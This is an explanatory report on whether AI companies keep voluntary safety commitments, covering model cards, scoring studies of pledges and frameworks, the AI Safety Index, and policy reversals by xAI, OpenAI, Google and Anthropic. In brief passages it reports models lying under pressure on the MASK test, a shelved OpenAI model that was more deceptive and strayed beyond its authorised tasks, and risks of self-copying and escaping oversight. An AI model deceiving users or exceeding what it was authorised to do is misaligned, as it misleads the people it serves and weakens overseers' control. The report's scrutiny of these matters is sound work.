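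In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitment to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Google replied that it was honoring the commitment and that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Part of the dispute was over what counts as a release. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Under that definition, a company could not delay a model card by calling its product a preview.

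Companies can also decide that a model doesn't need a card. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. This may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it also shows how much discretion a company has when it decides which models its promise covers.

A more ambiguous case came in March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in two versions, Thinking and the more expensive Pro. The title of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only the Thinking version. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author objected that Pro, the stronger version, had no published safety tests. They had previously run the Pro version of the earlier GPT-5.2 on a biology benchmark by mistake, at a cost of $6,000, and it did noticeably better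 than they had expected of the Thinking version.

After readers responded, Mahajan and the co-author corrected the post. Pro is probably the same model with more computing power for each answer, and OpenAI had argued in its GPT-5 card that tests of the ordinary version were good evidence about Pro. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI did not rely on it entirely at the time. It ran separate biology tests on GPT-5 Pro because the ordinary version was close to the company's "High" threshold and extra computing power could improve the results. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it did the same for GPT-5.4 Pro.

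These gaps, like the Seoul signers' missed deadlines, were easy to spot but had only minor consequences for the companies, in this case some bad press and a letter.

### How teams use documentation tools and checklists

Late and empty documents suggest that developers treat documentation as a chore for the end of a project. Bhat and colleagues tried moving it earlier by building DocML, an add-on to the notebook software in which data scientists write and test code. DocML shows the sections of a model card beside the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns the user on export if any are empty.

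A study tested DocML, a tool for documenting models, on 16 people, half of whom had the tool. Everyone first learned about model cards, then spent about 40 minutes choosing, modifying and documenting models. Three of the eight people with DocML added a section on ethics, for example to point out that the model used race as an input. None of the eight without it did.

With groups this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance about one time in five. The tool also did not improve accuracy. The researchers planted three inconsistencies between the code and its card, and most people in both groups fixed only one. They acknowledge that a laboratory session gives limited insight into how such reminders would work in an ordinary job, where people soon learn to click past a warning.

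Ethics checklists raise a similar problem, because people can tick a box without doing the work it describes. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They warn that a checklist may be misused unless it meets practitioners' needs, but they also concluded that it could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and give individual employees who push for fairness more influence, much as a public promise might. But the practitioners were describing what they thought would help, and the project did not measure whether teams with the checklist built fairer systems.

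A checklist general enough for every project may be too vague to use on any. In a follow-up study, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues examined how practitioners adapt a general fairness checklist to their own work. A team building a hospital scheduling system, for instance, would find it hard to answer "Have you tested for harm to different groups?" before deciding which groups and harms matter. Adapting the checklist takes time, so following it requires work even though it is free to download.

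Developers were also selective about which ethical issues they documented, according to interviews cited in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026). Some omissions are therefore deliberate rather than due to haste or ignorance, and a better template won't fix those.

For researchers, the main experiment has been at NeurIPS. In 2020 the conference required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it replaced the statement with its checklist. Both requirements applied to every submission at once, so there is no comparison group to show their effect. Authors also complete the checklist after they have done the research, as in the PLOS ONE trial, which makes an effect less likely. Authors who know about the checklist from the start might plan their research differently, but that would be hard to detect from the papers alone.

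### Whether writing a document can change a design

There is a good argument that filling in a model card can change what developers do. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report how well a model works for different groups of people. For example, a team that has to report a face-recognition model's error rate by age must first measure it. If the rate is 2% for people under 60 and 9% for people over 60, somebody will probably ask for more photographs of older people, which could improve the model before any customer reads the card.

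A model card can change a team's behavior only if the team writes it while it can still change the model and does the tests the card calls for. Most of the evidence suggests that developers do neither. They most often skip the sections that require new work, and Bhat and colleagues found that Hugging Face staff had written at least four of the site's cards on developers' behalf. There is some evidence that cards can influence developers, since a blank section in DocML prompted three users to think about race. But the researchers compared what people wrote, not whether they then built a different model.

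Automating model cards weakens the argument further. Rao and colleagues designed their tool to reduce the work of documenting risks, and readers preferred the result. But a developer who publishes a software-drafted risk report may never run the test that would have revealed a problem.

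## Scoring AI companies against their public commitments

A model card describes one model, so it would not show whether a company keeps wider promises, such as guarding its model weights against theft or telling governments about dangerous capabilities. Three groups of researchers have tried to score companies on these promises. All three worked from outside the companies, mostly using documents that the companies had chosen to publish.

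### From eight promises to 30 indicators

The 2023 White House commitments take up three pages and rarely specify how much a company must do. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the original wording, and set a test for each one. The commitment to study AI's risks to society, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams, which required a company to name such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

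Scoring the 16 signers took 480 judgments. For each one, the researchers looked for material the company itself had released by the end of 2024, including blog posts, research papers and safety policies, and ignored press reports and leaks. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). The whole team discussed each of the rest until it agreed on a score.

That level of agreement is moderate, roughly halfway between perfect agreement and the 50% or so expected from random guessing. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' vague wording. If two people who have studied the text disagree on a quarter of the cases, a company can sincerely believe it has kept a promise that its critics think it has broken.

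OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, with 4 points (13%). The mean score was 53.3%.

These figures come from the full text of the preprint. The abstract that Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives an average of 52%. Both abstracts put the average for protecting model weights at 17%, but the preprint's results section puts it at 22.9%. The difference comes from the data firm Palantir, which has no points for weight security in the 17% figure but all three in the detailed results. On either figure, companies scored lower on this commitment than on any other.

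### What a one or a zero means

Companies scored highest on watermarking, which here means marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. The average score was 92.2%, and 14 of the 16 companies got full marks. But half of the 16 were given the points even though they made no models that generate images or sound.

If those eight companies received all four watermarking points this way, 32 of the 256 points awarded in the study went to companies that had done nothing to earn them. Leaving those 32 judgments out lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%. The effect on a single company can be larger. A company with 13 points, four of them for watermarking models it doesn't make, would drop from 43% to 35%. The watermarking score still carries some information, since the eight companies that do make such models averaged 83.9% and one of them, Apple, got no points.

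A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, or too little, that a company had kept that part of the promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company might also have a good reason not to disclose its security measures, because describing how it protects its model weights could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so others could probably disclose more.

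A score of one can be just as misleading as a score of zero. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the same government-run consortium.

A yes-or-no indicator also doesn't measure how well a company did something. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, looked at "bug bounties", which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta had such programs, but they excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies, told Transformer that the promise was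 so vague that even a program with such gaps arguably satisfied it. Unless Microsoft widened its program in the following months, Wang and colleagues gave it full marks for a bounty that left out one of the main ways people misuse a model. A company also earns the point for testing its own models whether the tests take a week or six months. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week.

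The two assessments agree on at least one gap. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities. Wang and colleagues gave only OpenAI and Anthropic the point for covering all the named risks.

Scores like these depend on both how many of its commitments a company keeps and how much evidence it publishes. If one company keeps 80% of its commitments but publishes evidence for only half of those, it scores 40%. A second company that keeps 50% and publishes evidence for 90% of those scores 45%. The first company ranks lower even though it keeps more of its commitments, and it could double its score just by publishing the missing evidence.

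Companies probably disclose most readily what helps them sell their products. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. In model cards, developers likewise describe training far more often than limitations.

### Early signers and late signers

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6%. The two months between the signings are unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect.

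Being a large developer of advanced models, with the staff to write policies and reports, seems to matter much more for a company's score than signing early. Inflection signed in July with the leading companies but scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group. The other six July signers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and averaged 74.4%. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 40.7%.

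The companies would almost certainly have done some of what they promised without the pledge. A company that sells a model will describe its abilities whether or not it has pledged to. Other actions clearly came after the pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic got points for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, and the institute did not exist when they signed the pledge. The promise to share information with governments may have made those agreements easier to reach, but both companies might have wanted a good relationship with a new government body anyway.

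A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by June 2023, before anyone signed, and to comparable companies that never signed. Without either comparison, it is unclear how much of the 53% average is due to the pledge.

### Marking the text of safety frameworks

The White House commitments were short and general, but frontier safety frameworks run to many pages, so researchers can assess how much they commit a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit.

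Each framework receives a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it doesn't mention the subject. A phrase such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One criterion covers how much risk a company will accept, stated as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI's framework scored 10% on this criterion. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability.

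Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Several omissions were universal or nearly so:

- None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.
- None set a firm measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.
- Eight had no senior executive in charge of risk, and seven mentioned no internal audit.

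The low marks partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop these practices. Stelling and colleagues therefore calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was largest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Companies could already copy risk committees and auditors from banks, but nobody yet knows how to control a model that tries to escape oversight.

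But companies can easily copy a clause that may be hard to put into practice. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, came third overall with 24%, helped by a promise of annual external audits. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, a conflict of interest that the researchers disclose.

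The study scores companies' promises rather than their conduct. xAI earned one of the highest marks for its commitment to report risks publicly, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. The marks also don't measure whether a promised procedure is any good, so a company that sets a danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one. Companies can also change their commitments. The study marked a version of Anthropic's framework that the company replaced in February 2026 with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

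Still, the frameworks are better evidence than the White House scores of what companies would have done anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul promise can't have caused them. Six signers, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues wrote. Other companies, such as Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline. The timing makes it likely that the promise had an effect, though only on documents, by leading at least some of these companies to write a framework or to write it sooner. They could also see that laws might soon require one.

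### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims to measure companies' conduct more directly. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a survey, and five replied. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F, each grading only the areas they knew and deciding how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged across areas.

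Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The index lists OpenAI's grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another; its score was 2.28, on a scale where 2.0 is a C and 2.3 is a C+. Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute is an advocate as well as an examiner. Its website lists the index beside campaigns such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The indicators partly reflect this. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is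 whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company that tests its models carefully could still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

Such views probably lower everyone's grades, but they may also affect the ranking, because companies that talk about catastrophic risk look better to people who worry about it. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights openly. This complaint has some basis, since one indicator measures whether users can remove a model's safeguards, which open release makes easy. But openness doesn't fully explain why Mistral came last, because its model also had the worst average result on all four of the index's safety benchmarks, well behind the open models from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

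Incomplete disclosure also affects the index. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers had finished their work on GPT-5.5 only after the company had put the model into broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised this. Anthropic and Google may have avoided the same criticism because their entries give no timing. The institute did not grade companies on the security of model weights because they disclose so little about it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero.

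In the index's most important finding on commitments, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

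The four companies that retreated from their pledges also have the four best grades for their frameworks, so a good grade reflects how detailed a framework is more than how firm it is. The old wording may still have had some force, at least as something that employees and critics could cite. Rewriting a public pledge brings bad press, and a company has little reason to accept that unless it expects the pledge to get in its way.

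### Do better frameworks go with less harm?

The index grades both frameworks and what it calls current harms, so a reader can compare promises with something closer to results.

| Company | Published framework? | Framework grade | Current-harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
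| Z.ai | No | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | C− |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

A higher grade for harms means less harm. Z.ai and Alibaba have no frameworks, but they got slightly more than an F for frameworks because the reviewers gave the companies some credit for their safety teams.

The two sets of grades tend to rise and fall together, but almost entirely because of the top three companies. With the letters converted to numbers on the institute's scale, where a B− is 2.7 and an F is 0, the correlation is about 0.7 across all nine companies and about 0.1 without the top three (1 would be a perfect match). The five companies with frameworks average 1.5 for harms and the four without average 1.0, a gap of half a letter grade.

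Meta and xAI both have frameworks but got poor grades for harms. The reviewers marked xAI down because its Grok chatbot had mass-produced sexualised images of real people, including children. They marked Meta down over sexual companion chatbots and the safety of children on its platforms, which had led to a $375 million penalty in New Mexico. Ordinary safety benchmarks would not have predicted xAI's grade. The index gives Grok 4.3 the same average score as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on two Stanford benchmarks, yet Google got a C and xAI an F.

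xAI's and Meta's frameworks address catastrophes, not these harms. xAI's, for example, defines unacceptable misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each company could have followed its framework fully and still received the same grade for harms. The comparison therefore shows that readers can learn little from a framework about the damage a company's products are doing now, but not that the frameworks failed at what they were written to do.

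Z.ai and Alibaba have no published framework but scored better on harms than Meta or xAI. Chinese law is one likely reason. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and, for many services, to pass a security assessment before launch, and officials can fine a company or suspend its service. The institute attributes the two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, not to leadership on safety. In older industries, too, pledges seemed to work mainly when a regulator backed them. But DeepSeek is subject to the same laws and got a D−, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

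The Chinese companies may also look better because less becomes public about them. American companies face lawsuits that make internal documents public, and their chatbots have more users in countries where journalists can report freely. Anthropic's record of incidents includes a Chinese espionage campaign that used its Claude model, and outsiders know about the campaign because Anthropic detected and reported it.

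Even a perfect match between the two columns wouldn't show that frameworks reduce harm, because nine companies are too few and they differ in size, wealth, customers and legal system. Anthropic, for example, may have both a detailed framework and a relatively safe model because it employs many safety researchers, in which case the model would be just as safe without the framework. A scandal could also lead a company to write a better policy, so that harm improved the framework.

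The grades aren't independent of each other, either. The same panel produced both columns of grades, and a reviewer who thinks well of a company may mark it generously on everything. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how many reviewers graded both areas. The index also doesn't independently confirm the study by Stelling and colleagues, because the institute took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI.

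Following each company over time would be more informative. If Z.ai published a framework next year and its harms then fell while Alibaba's did not, that would be some evidence of an effect. The institute publishes the index twice a year and keeps most indicators the same so that companies can be tracked. But this summer it added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, both in the current-harms area, so a company's new grade for harms isn't directly comparable with its old one.

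## What companies did when a commitment became expensive

Scores and grades mostly measure what companies publish. A harder test of a promise is whether a company keeps it when doing so would delay a product, lose a customer or let a rival get ahead. Several AI companies have faced that choice since 2025, and their responses differed.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's promise is the easiest to check because it contained a number. xAI (2025) published a draft safety framework in February of that year and planned an updated version within three months, but took six. In xAI's framework of August 20, 2025, the company set a condition for deploying a system: "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2" on MASK. MASK is a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent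 belief and then contradicts it.

The passing standard was low, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong two weeks later, also objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk that a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from its developers', will cause a catastrophe.

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model. xAI released the model anyway, and the card did not mention the 50% limit. The company suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible for the rate, because it had taught the model to answer any request that was not clearly aimed at something prohibited. It saw no serious cause for concern because it expected people to use the model for coding, not as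 a general assistant.

The coding argument has some merit. xAI ran MASK on the model as a chatbot, without the tools a programmer would give it, and lying under pressure in conversation may not predict much about how it edits files. The model also refused every harmful request in xAI's main refusal test and was weaker than Grok 4 at tasks relevant to weapons and hacking. But the limit as xAI worded it made no exception for coding models, and xAI could have added one less than a week earlier. In the same card, xAI said it ran the tests because the model might be used as a general chatbot.

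In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding model, because it acts on files and programs instead of only producing text. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

Later models stayed close to the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page for another xAI model, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking (the article calls this an "honesty rate" but evidently means a dishonesty rate).

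xAI kept the limit in the framework it updated in December 2025, four months after exceeding it. By the following April it was measuring honesty on a "modified version" of MASK, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), which makes new results hard to compare with the old limit. In xAI's framework of June 2026, the passage on which risks the company accepts contains no numerical limit at all. xAI promises there to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

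xAI published both the limit and the result that exceeded it, so detection was certain. Critics wrote about it, and the model stayed on sale. As in the earlier example of a free promise, certain detection deters nobody if the penalty is small.

### Arguments about what a promise means

OpenAI and Google both said they had followed their frameworks. Gallagher writes about these disputes as a critic but includes the companies' replies.

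In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most advanced coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

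OpenAI defended itself by saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading may be what the drafters intended, since a model that can find security holes but can't carry out a long plan is less likely to escape anyone's control. But if the safeguards depend on an ability that nobody can measure well, nobody can show when OpenAI has to introduce them. OpenAI also offered this reading when it had a finished model to sell. The reading would have been more convincing if OpenAI had put it in a revision of the framework a few months earlier.

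Google's dispute was over Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. Google's framework promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

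When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson said that Google had also run additional evaluations, which confirmed that it could safely release the model. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that the public used a frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

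That inference is plausible but unproven, since extra computing time can also raise a score a lot. Whether the underlying model is new may not matter much, because the promise as quoted covers any material increase in performance, and a jump of 53 points is hard to call immaterial. But it requires Google to evaluate the model, and Google says it did. The evidence therefore supports a complaint about late disclosure and a changing explanation better than a claim that Google skipped the tests.

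### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed a safety promise before having to keep it. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and matched them with levels of protection. If a model reached a threshold before the matching protection was ready, Anthropic was supposed to pause.

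The policy always allowed exceptions, though, and they became broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes. The first version, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer was passing, or about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

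Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but it dropped its promise to pause and moved some stronger protections to its recommendations for the industry, such as security that could stop a foreign state from stealing its model weights.

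In return, Anthropic promised a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals that it will grade itself on. If a competitor has better safeguards, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer studies didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the higher protections. Anthropic said it could have defined those protections to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

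Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 and had helped develop the original idea, explained his own reasons at greater length. His first concern was that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to slow down or stop, at great cost to its business, so staff were under heavy pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky didn't think staff had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

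Karnofsky also thought the goals were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years their models would need protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to build that protection in time without a pause, possibly for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement didn't take effect soon. He worried that the effort to protect model weights had already drawn attention away from duller security work.

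Karnofsky doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve much. Without strong evidence of danger, he expected the company to look alarmist and some competitors to treat the pause as an opportunity. He did not believe any leading company would stop for long because of a policy like this. He thought it better to admit that early, because if Anthropic waited until the promise was about to constrain it, other companies would learn that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

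Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". His explanation fits the theory that companies keep burdensome promises only while their rivals do the same. In this case no rival had to break a promise first, because, in Gallagher's judgment, none had made one as strong as Anthropic's.

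Gallagher cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted this in July 2024. They argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who fund expensive training runs wouldn't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but later viewed it more favorably. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report won't draw the public scrutiny that breaking the old promise would have. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

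Their analysis also weakens the claim that Anthropic had no good alternative. Anthropic could have dropped the pause and still made firm promises that would have been little burden, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before releasing a very capable model. Williams and Freund add that a company that thinks only regulation can solve the problem should campaign harder for regulation.

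### The document Anthropic wrote for California

California's Senate Bill 53 made safety frameworks mandatory but leaves most of their content to the developers. Whatever a company puts into the framework it publishes under the law becomes legally binding, but its commitments elsewhere remain voluntary.

Anthropic endorsed the bill. Shortly before it took effect, the company published a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it instead of using the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic mentions the framework in one sentence of its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, as part of how it meets such laws.

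Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the older policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. On this account, the law enforced only Anthropic's vague promises and not its detailed ones, so the company changed only its voluntary policy when it dropped the pause commitment. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against the compliance framework, because it designed the document to be easy to satisfy.

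There is a reasonable case for keeping two documents, since a company that faces a fine for missing a target will set fewer and easier targets, and Anthropic says it wants the goals in its Roadmap to be ambitious. But a promise to pause is not that kind of goal, and if Anthropic had meant it to be firm, the compliance framework would have been an obvious place to put it.

xAI did put a firm number in its document for California. It stated that its December 2025 framework complied with the same law, and that framework contained the 50% limit on dishonesty. The number was gone six months later. The new version borrows many of its terms from a European code of practice, so xAI may have rewritten the document mainly for European regulators. Either way, a law that requires companies to follow their own frameworks can't stop them from replacing a precise promise with a vague one.

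### Bans on military use

Companies have also withdrawn promises about how their technology may be used. In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from the forbidden uses in its usage policy, though it still prohibited using its services to develop weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values.

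Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest index highlights the military's use of AI from companies that once broadly prohibited it. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said the companies' position had changed, pointing to work with the military by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others.

A ban on military customers costs a company little until armed forces want to buy its product. The companies' motives may have been mixed, since someone who opposed military AI in 2018 could sincerely have changed their mind after Russia invaded Ukraine. But a change of mind deserves more suspicion when it opens a large new market than when it closes one.

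Anthropic kept two narrower limits despite serious consequences. It sought assurances from the Pentagon that nobody would use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation 2–1, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November that the appeals ruling still stood.

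Anthropic could point to its usage policy, which prohibits weapons design and tracking people without their consent. But it can rewrite that policy whenever it likes, as OpenAI did with its own, so the policy alone doesn't explain why Anthropic held out. Its leaders may simply have cared about these two limits. The refusal also put only part of the company's business at risk, while a long pause in development would have threatened all of it. A company can plausibly keep a promise when part of its business is at risk and still abandon one that threatens the whole company.

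### Other promises kept at a cost

The best evidence that a written commitment changed a company's behavior comes from the policy that Anthropic later loosened. The old version required a stricter level of protection, called ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic introduced these protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that this risk was low. They include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content.

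Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these safeguards. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks on these topics without this policy or a very similar one.

According to Karnofsky, engineers had to build the classifiers into the product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, and with partners who sell access to Claude on their own platforms. He says most of these people had other priorities but cooperated because the goal was public and the company's leaders supported it. When someone suggested weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next public report.

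In theory, a public promise should have this effect because it strengthens the position of employees who want the company to keep it. Karnofsky was an insider defending a new policy that relies on the same effect, so he had some reason to emphasise it. He was also unsure whether the jailbreak work had been worth all the effort.

Anthropic has met at least one goal under the new, non-binding system. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October, almost three months early. This is mild evidence that a goal can work without a penalty for missing it. But Anthropic chose a goal it was already moderately confident it could reach, judged the result itself, and did not have to delay a product to meet it.

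In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost weeks of time and the money it had spent on the abandoned version.

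It isn't clear that a public promise led to this decision. "Company standards" could mean the Preparedness Framework or an internal standard that outsiders have never seen. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Even so, the decision shows that safety tests can stop a launch at a company under strong competitive pressure.

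Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record by saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms under Chinese government control. Amodei chose these examples himself to answer critics.

### A pause without a promise

Anthropic announced a pause nine months after dropping its commitment to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for an industry-wide slowdown and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The main one was to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

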